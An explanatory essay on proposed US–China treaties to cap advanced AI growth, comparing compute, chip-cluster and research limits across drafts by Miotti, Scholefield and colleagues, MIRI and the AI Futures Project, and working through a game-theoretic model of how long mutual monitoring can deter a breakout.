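# Treaties to cap the growth of advanced AI: making limits both safe and acceptable

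## What would a treaty capping AI growth do, and why is it hard to design?

A treaty cap on artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement among states that none of them, and no company within their borders, will develop AI past a set limit. The limit could apply to the computing power behind a system, the number of chips a country may run, what a system can do, or how fast any of these grows. A cap that forbids every further advance for a time is called a pause. No such treaty exists, but researchers have been drafting them since 2023. The later drafts start with the United States and China, where most of the work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, takes place. The drafters worry most about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. They want states to hold off building it until somebody knows how to keep it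 under control.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes AI developers as stuck in a collective action problem. It notes that Elon Musk has indicated he is in the race because he believes it would happen without him. A treaty would let each side slow down knowing that the others had slowed too, an assurance that worried developers can't get by holding back on their own.

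### How AI becomes more capable

A current AI model is a set of numbers, hundreds of billions of them or more, that determine how it responds to a user's input. Engineers produce these numbers by training the model, which means running a program that repeatedly adjusts them against a large body of data until the responses improve. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write some code, is called inference. Both training and inference use compute, meaning specialised chips and the electricity to run them. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a model's training compute is the total used to train it.

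Developers can make a model more capable by using more compute, better algorithms, or more and better data. The effect of compute is fairly regular. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points to "scaling laws", the observed tendency of capability to rise with training compute. These are patterns in past results rather than physical laws, so compute is only a rough proxy for danger.

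Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues, citing a 2024 estimate, put this algorithmic progress at about a factor of three a year. At that rate, a model that takes a month to train on 900 chips could be trained in the same time on 300 chips a year later and on 100 the year after that. The rate is an average, and some gains come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress.

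Of the three ingredients, compute is the easiest for governments to control. An algorithm is an idea that can be sent in an email. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, found algorithms "hard to quantify" and knew of no standard way to measure the amount and quality of training data. Scholefield and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from another team, call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that outsiders can find it, sellers can withhold it, and inspectors can count it.

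A cap would be easier to enforce because frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips that ordinary consumers do not buy. *Taking control* (2023), an early policy paper by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, based its case on this difference in hardware and on the small number of data centres powerful enough for frontier training. Scott Alexander makes a similar point about the supply chain in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design AI chips, and a few manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel and China's SMIC, can produce them. Alexander, who supports a treaty, calls control of this supply "easy", but that understates the difficulty, because two rival governments would have to do it together.

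Even complete control over chips would leave gaps. If states limit only the size of training runs, better algorithms will still produce more capable models within the limit, which is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict some research. Newer "reasoning" models gain capability by computing for longer at inference, so training compute is a less complete measure of what models can do than it used to be. And if a dangerous model has already been trained, a limit on training comes too late, and governments would have to control who runs it.

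### How a cap differs from other controls

A safety standard governs how a developer proceeds. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to identify models with "systemic risk", and President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of very large models to report to the government. Both used a numerical threshold, but a developer who met the requirements could keep building larger models, so neither capped growth.

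Export controls govern who gets AI chips. A state can refuse to sell its best hardware to a rival while rapidly advancing its own AI, so such controls may widen a lead without limiting the leading states. Scher and colleagues still want export controls to support their treaty. The parties, meaning states that have joined, would withhold AI chips and chip-making equipment from non-parties.

A voluntary pause binds only the company that adopts it, and that company can end it at any time. Even if the whole United States stopped on its own, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but other countries continued, the next contender would probably need a couple of years. These 2025 estimates are rough, and nobody knows how far the most advanced AI then was from superintelligence, but they explain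 why the drafters insist that a treaty cover every country that could build superintelligence.

### Strict enough and tolerable enough

Two rival states might agree to cap training runs at 200 units of compute (the numbers here are invented), not knowing that a run of 100 units would, today, produce a system that nobody could control. One of them could then build that system while both complied with the treaty.

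Suppose they set the cap at 50 units instead. That is safe on the day of signing, but if algorithms improve threefold each year, the dangerous system will need only 50 units after about eight months and 33 after a year. The cap would then fail, again without anyone cheating.

So they choose 5, which would hold for a little under three years, but a cap this low is harder to accept. It stops companies from training new models of a size they already sell. To enforce it, inspectors must look into more and smaller computing facilities, including some that the military would rather not show to foreigners. The state that was ahead has given up its lead, its companies lobby against the treaty, and its officials suspect the other side of hiding chips. Its government may then refuse to ratify, sign and cheat, or withdraw after the next election. If the parties abandon the cap, it will fail to prevent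 the danger, as a cap of 200 would.

A real treaty would face both problems at once, because no one can say what scale of training would produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues therefore set their limit low. They also accept that, with a threefold improvement each year and no restrictions on research, the smallest cluster worth monitoring would shrink to a third of its size every year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

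Scher and colleagues would let existing AI chips keep running under inspection, so that people can go on using today's AI. They accept that a country could then break out quickly, meaning that it could advance past the cap and seize a decisive lead. If states instead destroyed their AI chips and dismantled the factories, a country that wanted to break out might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others ample time to stop it. Scher and colleagues describe their choice as balancing "political viability and efficacy" and admit that they may have struck the balance in the wrong place.

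Equal limits can also affect countries unequally. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead". Alexander thinks China would plausibly accept a deal, partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. If he is right, that tie gives the United States a reason to refuse, and the drafters have to offer it something else.

### Four proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early statement of the idea, written while Miotti was at the AI company Conjecture; later papers credit Wasil as co-author. It is a complete legal text that borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would ban all systems above a compute ceiling, civilian or military, regulate those in a band below it, and prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence outright. They would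 review the ceiling at least once a year, since Miotti expected that it would have to fall as algorithms improved. The preamble describes the danger from uncontrolled systems or human misuse as at least as great as that of nuclear war. Miotti left most of the details of inspection and enforcement to later negotiation.

Rebecca Scholefield and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory and Samuel Martin, an independent researcher, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers would submit models above a compute threshold to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced AI. States would pause a model's development only if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly explains that the treaty affects development only once models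 come close to being able to cause global threats. Scholefield and colleagues assume less about the danger than the other drafters do, acknowledging that experts disagree about how likely or how near a loss of human control is. That probably makes their treaty the easiest of the four to sign, but it depends heavily on the tests, and they concede that nobody yet knows how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive.

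Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, wrote the strictest draft treaty. They released it in 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They aim to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, by limiting training, monitoring chips and banning certain research. They think developers are not on course to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match human interests, and that a misaligned superintelligence would plausibly cause human extinction. For less pessimistic readers, they add that a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop.

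In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It is a year-by-year scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the United States and China slow down together, check on each other, and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2040*, the present race will probably end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The risk of concentrated power gives people who doubt the extinction risk a reason to consider the plan.

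MIRI and Plan A agree on most of the danger but disagree about how long a treaty can last. Plan A expects any deal to decay, so it would use the time to raise capability under supervision and put the resulting AI to work on alignment. As quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, it says a full stop becomes the better choice if the deal is stable and if more capable AI early on would add little to safety, or more risk than help. Plan A also differs from MIRI in what it would limit, since governments would try to hold back algorithmic progress while the world went on building data centres. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred the reverse, with tight limits on chips and algorithms left to advance. Another thought both approaches too weak as long as researchers could publish an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware.

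### The case against any cap

Many people reject the premise. Semafor's *View*, a column on Plan A, reports that AI accelerationists, who want development to go faster, dismiss the "doomer" idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, most respondents at top AI conferences did not give even a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, though 38% did. Societies have usually dealt with dangerous technology by building defences and adapting, and attempts to hold technology back have a poor record. Even Alexander grants that, in small doses, such attempts cause preventable poverty and death. On this view, a cap would bring certain losses in medicine and growth in return for protection against a speculative harm. Scher and colleagues answer that AI may produce weapons, perhaps biological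 ones, that are cheap to use and too hard to defend against, and that defences may arrive after the attack. That worry is plausible, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely such an outcome is.

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, objects for a different reason. He agrees that the present race between a few private laboratories is not ideal. But as Marketing AI Institute reports his argument, a ban could end with superintelligence being built by a consortium of governments, which already control armies and police. This objection applies to some proposals more than others. Miotti's international agency would itself do research on highly powerful AI, and Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions, whereas Scholefield and colleagues allow no exemption for an international laboratory. Scher and colleagues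 reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the technology, with almost no public oversight. Both fears depend on superintelligence being within reach. Alexander writes that if AI brings only a few useful inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the question hardly matters.

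## What should be capped, and at what level?

Scher and colleagues propose limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. In principle, they would prefer to limit capability, which would directly address the drafters' fear of what AI systems may become able to do. Under a capability limit, governments would test each new model and stop any that could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out AI research by itself. This would allow large, harmless models and stop small, dangerous ones.

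### Limits on tested capability

A capability limit takes effect late, because by the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, the developer already has it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few. The leading openly released models are about a terabyte in size, which fits on a portable drive. A state that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy. Scholefield and colleagues propose that public institutes test models at intervals during development. This would catch some dangerous models earlier, but a model could still become dangerous between tests.

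Test results are also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording a test's prompts can change a model's score significantly. They also cite Righetti's argument that we learn more when a model fails a test than when it passes. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that answers them well might still be no use in a laboratory. Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with an AI's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to supply positive evidence that a model is safe. Unclear evidence would then count against the developer, although governments would still have to agree on how much evidence is enough.

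A state could pass the tests by hiding what its model can do. Some developers claim to get better results from their own models than outside testers do, because they know how to prompt the models. The same knowledge would help them make a model look weak. A state could also submit an early version and improve it after the inspectors leave.

Miotti's ban on human-level AI and superintelligence is also a capability limit, and it would still apply if someone found a much cheaper way to build them. But his treaty defines human-level AI as AI that matches people "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and rival governments could argue for years over whether a particular system met that definition.

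### Limits on training compute

A numerical limit is harder to dispute. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a model for their thresholds. They would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would report its plans, hand over the code and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could continue training models that predate the treaty, but with no more than 10^23 additional FLOP. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP.

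Developers already train models with far more compute than these limits allow. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train, four times the proposed maximum. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit as of mid-2025. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the limit. Many companies don't publish their training compute, so there may already have been a larger run. Epoch finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 10^24 limit would return the largest runs to their size nearly four years before Grok 4.

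Scher and colleagues think that models trained with 10^24 FLOP would not be dangerous if developers used the algorithms of mid-2025, and they want the cap to leave some room for better algorithms. They call their numbers best guesses. Miotti chose the same figure for his ban in 2023, with regulation starting at 10^21 FLOP. Between those two levels, developers would have to show that they were taking precautions such as outside audits and risk assessments. His ban also covers possession and use, which makes it much harsher today than in 2023. A state that joined now would have to switch off dozens of existing models, which the MIRI draft would let it keep.

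Scholefield and colleagues give no figure for the compute threshold in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. They would let AI safety institutes choose the threshold, decide how to calculate it, and add other measures if compute proved inadequate. Crossing the threshold leads to an audit, not a ban, so setting it somewhat too low would take up developers' time and add paperwork but wouldn't stop their work. Some of the proposals they review do give figures. Robert Trager and colleagues suggest regulation above 10^24 FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI suggests it above 10^25. Tolga Bilge would reserve runs above 10^23 for a joint international laboratory and forbid everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5×10^25.

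| Training compute (FLOP) | Proposed limit, existing rule or model |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | Regulation begins under Miotti's treaty |
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins under the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| 10^23 | Maximum further training for older models in the same draft; Bilge's threshold for a joint laboratory |
| 10^24 | Ban in both Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft |
| 4×10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 |
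| 10^25 | "Systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act; PauseAI's threshold |
| 2.5×10^25 | Bilge's ban |
| 10^26 | Reporting under President Biden's 2023 order |
| 5×10^26 | Grok 4 |

A low threshold also covers many more developers. Epoch AI warns that its projections may understate the number of published models above a level such as 10^23 FLOP by a factor of four, so governments that set a low threshold would not know exactly how many projects it would cover.

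States could get around a limit on training runs in several ways. A developer could train a model up to the limit, stop, and start a second run on the result, unless the treaty adds the two together. It could use a large existing model to write training material for a small new one, since running the large model doesn't count as training. A state might also claim that operations on less precise numbers should count for less, because chips can do more of them per second. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this dispute by counting either the raw number of operations or its equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher. A limit on each run also doesn't limit the total computing a company does. Epoch AI's estimates of spending by the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai separate the final training run from a company's research compute as a whole. A company could do any number of small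 experiments and use the results to improve the one large run it may still make.

More broadly, compute is only a rough guide to a model's capability, which is itself only a rough guide to its danger. A very large model that only drives cars may be harmless, which is why the MIRI draft needs exceptions. Algorithms also improve each year, so the same compute produces more capable models. Researchers disagree on whether to count only the initial training or also later refinement and the computing done at inference. A treaty could instead limit the number of parameters in a model (the values that training adjusts), but Heim and Koessler, among others, find parameters harder to monitor than compute. Scholefield and colleagues call compute thresholds "necessary if imperfect", which seems fair if the treaty also limits something else.

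### Limits on chips

One candidate is the size of a chip cluster. Scher and colleagues would require every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips they use as a unit, to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Somebody using 16 H100s efficiently outside the inspected sites could reach 10^22 FLOP, the level where monitoring should start, in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10^24.

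A cluster limit catches preparations for a forbidden training run before the run begins, but it misses large numbers of small clusters that cooperate. A thousand groups of 16 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 18 hours if working at a distance didn't slow them down. With the algorithms of 2025 it would slow them greatly, because training needs very fast connections between chips. But Barnett points out that both frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods of distributed training. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, have a fast enough connection or work on the same task. It also limits a cluster's memory, to make distributed training harder. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no memory limit and notes that 16 chips is already twice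 what the book called clearly safe. Scher and colleagues say that the limit may have to fall to 8 chips, although they expect even clusters of 100 to be difficult to find.

Governments could also limit how many chips factories make. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China set an annual maximum, high enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth. This would stop a party from stockpiling hardware, leaving the treaty and then racing ahead. The cap would do little at first, because the chips already in use last for several years. Much of the burden would also fall on people who train no frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the treaty counted chips, manufacturers could make each one more powerful. If it counted total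 performance, they could describe their products as something other than AI chips, since no sharp line separates the two. To close this gap, the MIRI draft includes any hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI.

A limit on growth would be easier to accept. If states let the largest training run double each year instead of growing fivefold, nobody would have to scrap a data centre or give up a model, and companies could still plan for expansion. But if algorithms also improved threefold a year, the effective size of the largest run would still grow sixfold annually, compared with fifteenfold without the treaty. States would also have a reason to do one enormous run just before the treaty began, to start from a higher base. A growth limit might suit governments that want a few more years to prepare, but it can't achieve the halt that MIRI wants.

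### How a fixed cap loosens

Better algorithms raise the capability that a fixed compute cap allows. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, after t years a run of C FLOP will achieve what takes C × r^t FLOP today. To hold capability constant, the parties must lower the cap from C to C ÷ r^t.

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, it will be 27 times as efficient after three years. A training run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP would then match a run of 2.7×10^25 FLOP today, which is nearly seven times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. To prevent that, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 3.7×10^22 FLOP over those three years.

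The threefold rate is based on models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, cites similar figures: one estimate that the necessary compute halves every eight months, another of about threefold a year, and a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Other recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI now describes the annual fall as several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, so sixfold is a reasonable middle case. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by one of its researchers, estimates 16 to 60-fold using models from 2023 to 2025.

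| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10^24 run would match after three years, in today's FLOP | Cap needed after three years to hold capability constant | Time until a 10^22 run matches a 10^24 run today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7×10^25 | 3.7×10^22 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.2×10^26 | 4.6×10^21 | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 4.1×10^27 | 2.4×10^20 | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 2.2×10^29 | 4.6×10^18 | 1.1 years |

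The last column matters because the 16 chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored can perform 10^22 FLOP in a week. If progress is threefold a year, such a cluster will be able to do in a week what the draft would ban today after about four years. If it is 60-fold, that will take just over one year. The cap needed after three years would then be so low that a single H100 could reach it in about an hour and a quarter, which would make a limit on training compute pointless.

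The highest figures may be overstated. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on test questions or tuned for the tests, which makes them look more capable than they are. Reasoning models also get some of their ability from extra computing at inference, so comparing models by training compute alone overstates the gains from better algorithms. MIRI's estimate is of "catch-up" progress, which is how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. It helps predict how soon a small group could reproduce today's best models, but is less directly relevant to how soon anyone could build something better. Epoch AI warns that all such estimates depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change a result almost tenfold. A treaty has to work despite that uncertainty. If negotiators plan for threefold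 progress a year and the true figure is sixfold, their cap will be eight times too high after three years.

### Restrictions on research

The parties could lower the cap every year, but each reduction would bring more computers under inspection and forbid more ordinary work. Scher and colleagues would therefore try to stop the algorithms from improving. They would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train, and research into training across scattered sites. They would also restrict work on better AI chips and chip manufacturing, since more efficient hardware would be easier to hide. The treaty's technical body would decide which restricted topics researchers may pursue under supervision and which are prohibited. States would also have to prevent funding, teaching and publication on prohibited topics. Research on particular applications,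 such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

These restrictions are meant to catch developments that hardware limits would miss, including the sudden discovery of a design that needs hardly any specialised chips. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want it to be possible to extend the rules beyond today's methods, for example to AI modelled on the brain. In effect, they assume that such a discovery would take an organised effort. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Barnett thinks that a government would struggle to recruit many of those people into a secret programme without anyone noticing. The MIRI draft concedes that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

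The obvious objection is that governments should not forbid people from thinking about mathematics and sharing what they find. A ban on teaching and publishing would restrict universities, and officials could use it against researchers they disliked for other reasons. There is an uneasy precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has no connection with the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing what it presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues expect that penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that states consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against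 humanity.

The ban's scope would also be hard to define. A way to train a medical model with half the compute might work equally well for a general-purpose one, so a state could describe its frontier research as drug discovery and stay within the wording for some time. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers. According to Epoch AI, most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Collecting good text looks much less like banned research than designing a new algorithm does. The MIRI draft therefore includes data selection and generation among the methods that inspectors must approve for larger runs, which widens the ban further.

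Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". But they argue that a limit on compute alone would fail as algorithms improved, unless governments went as far as monitoring ordinary people's computers. They hope the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, though they accept that the rules may have to be fairly broad within it.

This reply is strong if the aim is to halt AI for decades, but weaker for a short pause, when a low cap could offset some progress. Barnett thinks governments would need at least some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. But if progress is threefold a year, a cap set nine times lower than necessary would hold for two years without any restrictions on research. Negotiators could therefore allow more research by accepting a stricter limit on compute, though the treaty would expire sooner.

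### Capability from inference and from AI researchers

A cap on training also doesn't limit the ability that reasoning models gain at inference. If a model trained within the cap became dangerous after running for a week on 50,000 chips, the cap would not prevent it. Barnett notes that computing on this scale might be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already watch. The parties could then add a limit on inference, but they would have to distinguish dangerous uses from ordinary service to millions of harmless customers.

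AI systems that do AI research present a more serious problem. Such a system could search for better algorithms using only inference, without a training run that a treaty could forbid. If its discoveries raised the rate of algorithmic progress from threefold to sixfold a year, the time before 16 unmonitored chips could match today's 10^24 run would shrink from 4.2 years to 2.6. Interviews with human researchers would reveal little if software were doing the work. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AI can automate AI research, which might happen well before superintelligence.

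They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence in this way. That judgement is now more than a year old, and Barnett says AI companies are racing to automate their own research. If one of them succeeds before a treaty takes effect, governments would have to control what existing models do, either by checking for forbidden research or by allowing chips to run only approved models. Barnett also thinks a dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster small enough to escape inspection, so governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters too.

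## When does each side gain more by keeping the cap than by breaking it?

After two governments sign a treaty, each has to keep choosing whether to comply. Both would be safer if both complied. But a government that broke the treaty alone might end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world, and each has to worry that the other is planning to do so. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, after a story in which two suspects each get a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Both therefore confess, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet.

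*Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan (2026), examines how long two rival AI powers could keep up a pause that each is free to refuse. The leader is six months ahead of the follower. In the main example, survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one breaks the pause and the other does not respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

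| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| T: it breaks out and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| R: both race openly | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: it waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

If its rival pauses, a country gets a payoff of 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Advancing is better either way, so without monitoring both countries advance and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both paused. Each country would therefore give up at most 1.5 to escape the race, including the burden of inspection.

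### How much monitoring is enough

In Gan's game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret programme if one existed. If the follower refuses, the two countries race. If it accepts, each country's payoff falls by 27 invented units for every unit of m, and each then decides privately whether to pause or advance. If inspectors discover a breakout within the response window of w months, the other country restarts its own programme and both get R. If they discover it later or never, the cheat gets T.

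Discoveries come at random, so the chance that inspectors find nothing in w months is e^(−mw). A country that cheats is betting on that chance, and the bet isn't worth taking as long as

C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

which is the same as

m ≥ ln((T − R) ÷ (C − R)) ÷ w.

With Gan's numbers, the logarithm is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so the inspectors need to average 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months.

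A 32% chance of discovering a breakout in time is enough to deter one, even though the breakout would succeed the other 68% of the time, because a cheat has more to lose than to gain. Success would raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, a gain of 0.7, while discovery would cut it to 1.0, a loss of 1.5. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss are both about 0.48, so a government that calculates rationally has no reason to try.

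Few governments would find this comforting, since leaders sometimes gamble when they shouldn't. To cut the chance of a successful breakout to 10%, the inspectors would need 0.19 discoveries a month, six times as many. Neither country would pay for that. Each accepts monitoring only if what remains after the bill is at least as good as racing, which means that

m ≤ (C − R) ÷ 27 = 0.056.

Even at this maximum, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time.

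The two conditions together set a minimum response window, w. Deterrence requires at least 0.383 ÷ w and the countries will accept at most 0.056, so both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window. If the window is shorter, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the inspections would be so burdensome that the countries would prefer to race.

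The threat to respond must also be believable. Once inspectors have found a breakout, the other government gets a payoff of 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting, so it will restart. If racing were so dangerous that waiting was better, a cheat could ignore the threat, and monitoring would not deter it, however thorough.

Gan's deterrence condition has a long history in the study of inspections. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) describe games between an inspector and a party that may have an interest in breaking its obligations. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) uses the same test as Gan: inspections deter when the inspected party expects to gain less by violating an agreement than by keeping it. In the chapter *Inspector Leadership* of *Compliance Quantified*, Avenhaus and Canty (1996) also discuss false alarms, which Gan leaves out. They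 point out that both sides want to avoid false alarms, and that inspected parties obey the rules in the vast majority of cases.

Gan assumes that every discovery is genuine. Suppose an honest country had a 1% chance each month of setting off a false alarm (an invented figure). Over a three-year pause, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 30%, close to the 32% chance of catching a real breakout in time. A government that restarted its programme at every alarm might destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping, but if it waited to be sure, it would use up part of its response window.

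### Why the window shrinks

A follower can advance by copying what the leader has worked out or by doing its own research. In Gan's example, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down and needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. Both the gap and the time needed to close it are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the 81% to fit them.

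Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months, so it grows 16-fold in two years. He also assumes diminishing returns, so 16 times the compute makes research only four times as fast. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 catches the frozen leader in 8.61 months. If it starts in month 24, it needs only 5.74 months, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

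As the window shrinks, inspectors must work faster, which costs more. At month 18, deterrence requires 0.054 discoveries a month, and each country keeps 1.04 after inspection costs, barely more than it would get from racing. By month 24, deterrence requires 0.067 discoveries a month, which leaves each country with 0.70, and both would rather race. The agreement stops being worth its cost at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below the critical window. Gan calls this shrinking window the agreement's clock. Plan A's five-year pause would run more than three years past month 18.9 unless something slowed the clock or made a shorter window sufficient.

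How long cooperation lasts depends mainly on the supply of chips. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. The MIRI draft's limit on chip production would therefore help preserve the response window, apart from its effect on legal training. In Gan's equations, if the follower's research capacity didn't grow, the window would start longer than 12 months and would not shrink during the pause. Better algorithms could still shrink it, because they allow more research on the same chips.

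### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Response window at the start (months) | Window needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | 13.79 | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 12.0 | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| The follower relies more on its own research (59% of its initial progress, not 19%) | 7.6 | 6.89 | 2.5 |
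| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | 4.4 | 6.89 | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 6.89 | 12.4 |

Halving the cost of monitoring effectively makes the agreement last for the whole three-year pause that Gan considers. After month 31.8, a secret programme could not catch up before the pause ended, so his game no longer applies.

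The date falls sharply if the compliant country is slow to respond. It drops from 18.9 to 14.8 if the country takes one month to restart its programme, and to 10.9 if it takes two. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises a related problem with chips that enforce a treaty's limits themselves. A cheat could spend months secretly learning how to disable the restrictions, and its rival would then have to learn the same thing before it could respond. When governments merely monitor each other, the injured side can abandon the limits at once, which leaves the cheat with less to gain, even though it makes the treaty look fragile.

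Gan's most attractive proposal is to have both countries carry out the same safety research and let inspectors verify that they do. In his simulation, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. Matching the leader's rate cuts the chance of catastrophe after a three-year pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in his game, which raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Because a country that cheats now gives up more, breaking out is less tempting, and both countries are willing to pay more for inspectors. The treaty then lasts until month 25.5. Verifying the research would make monitoring more expensive, but the treaty would still last longer if the cost rose by less than 27%. Gan assumes that safety research doesn't also make AI more capable. If it did, the follower could use it to catch up, and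 the treaty would gain fewer extra months.

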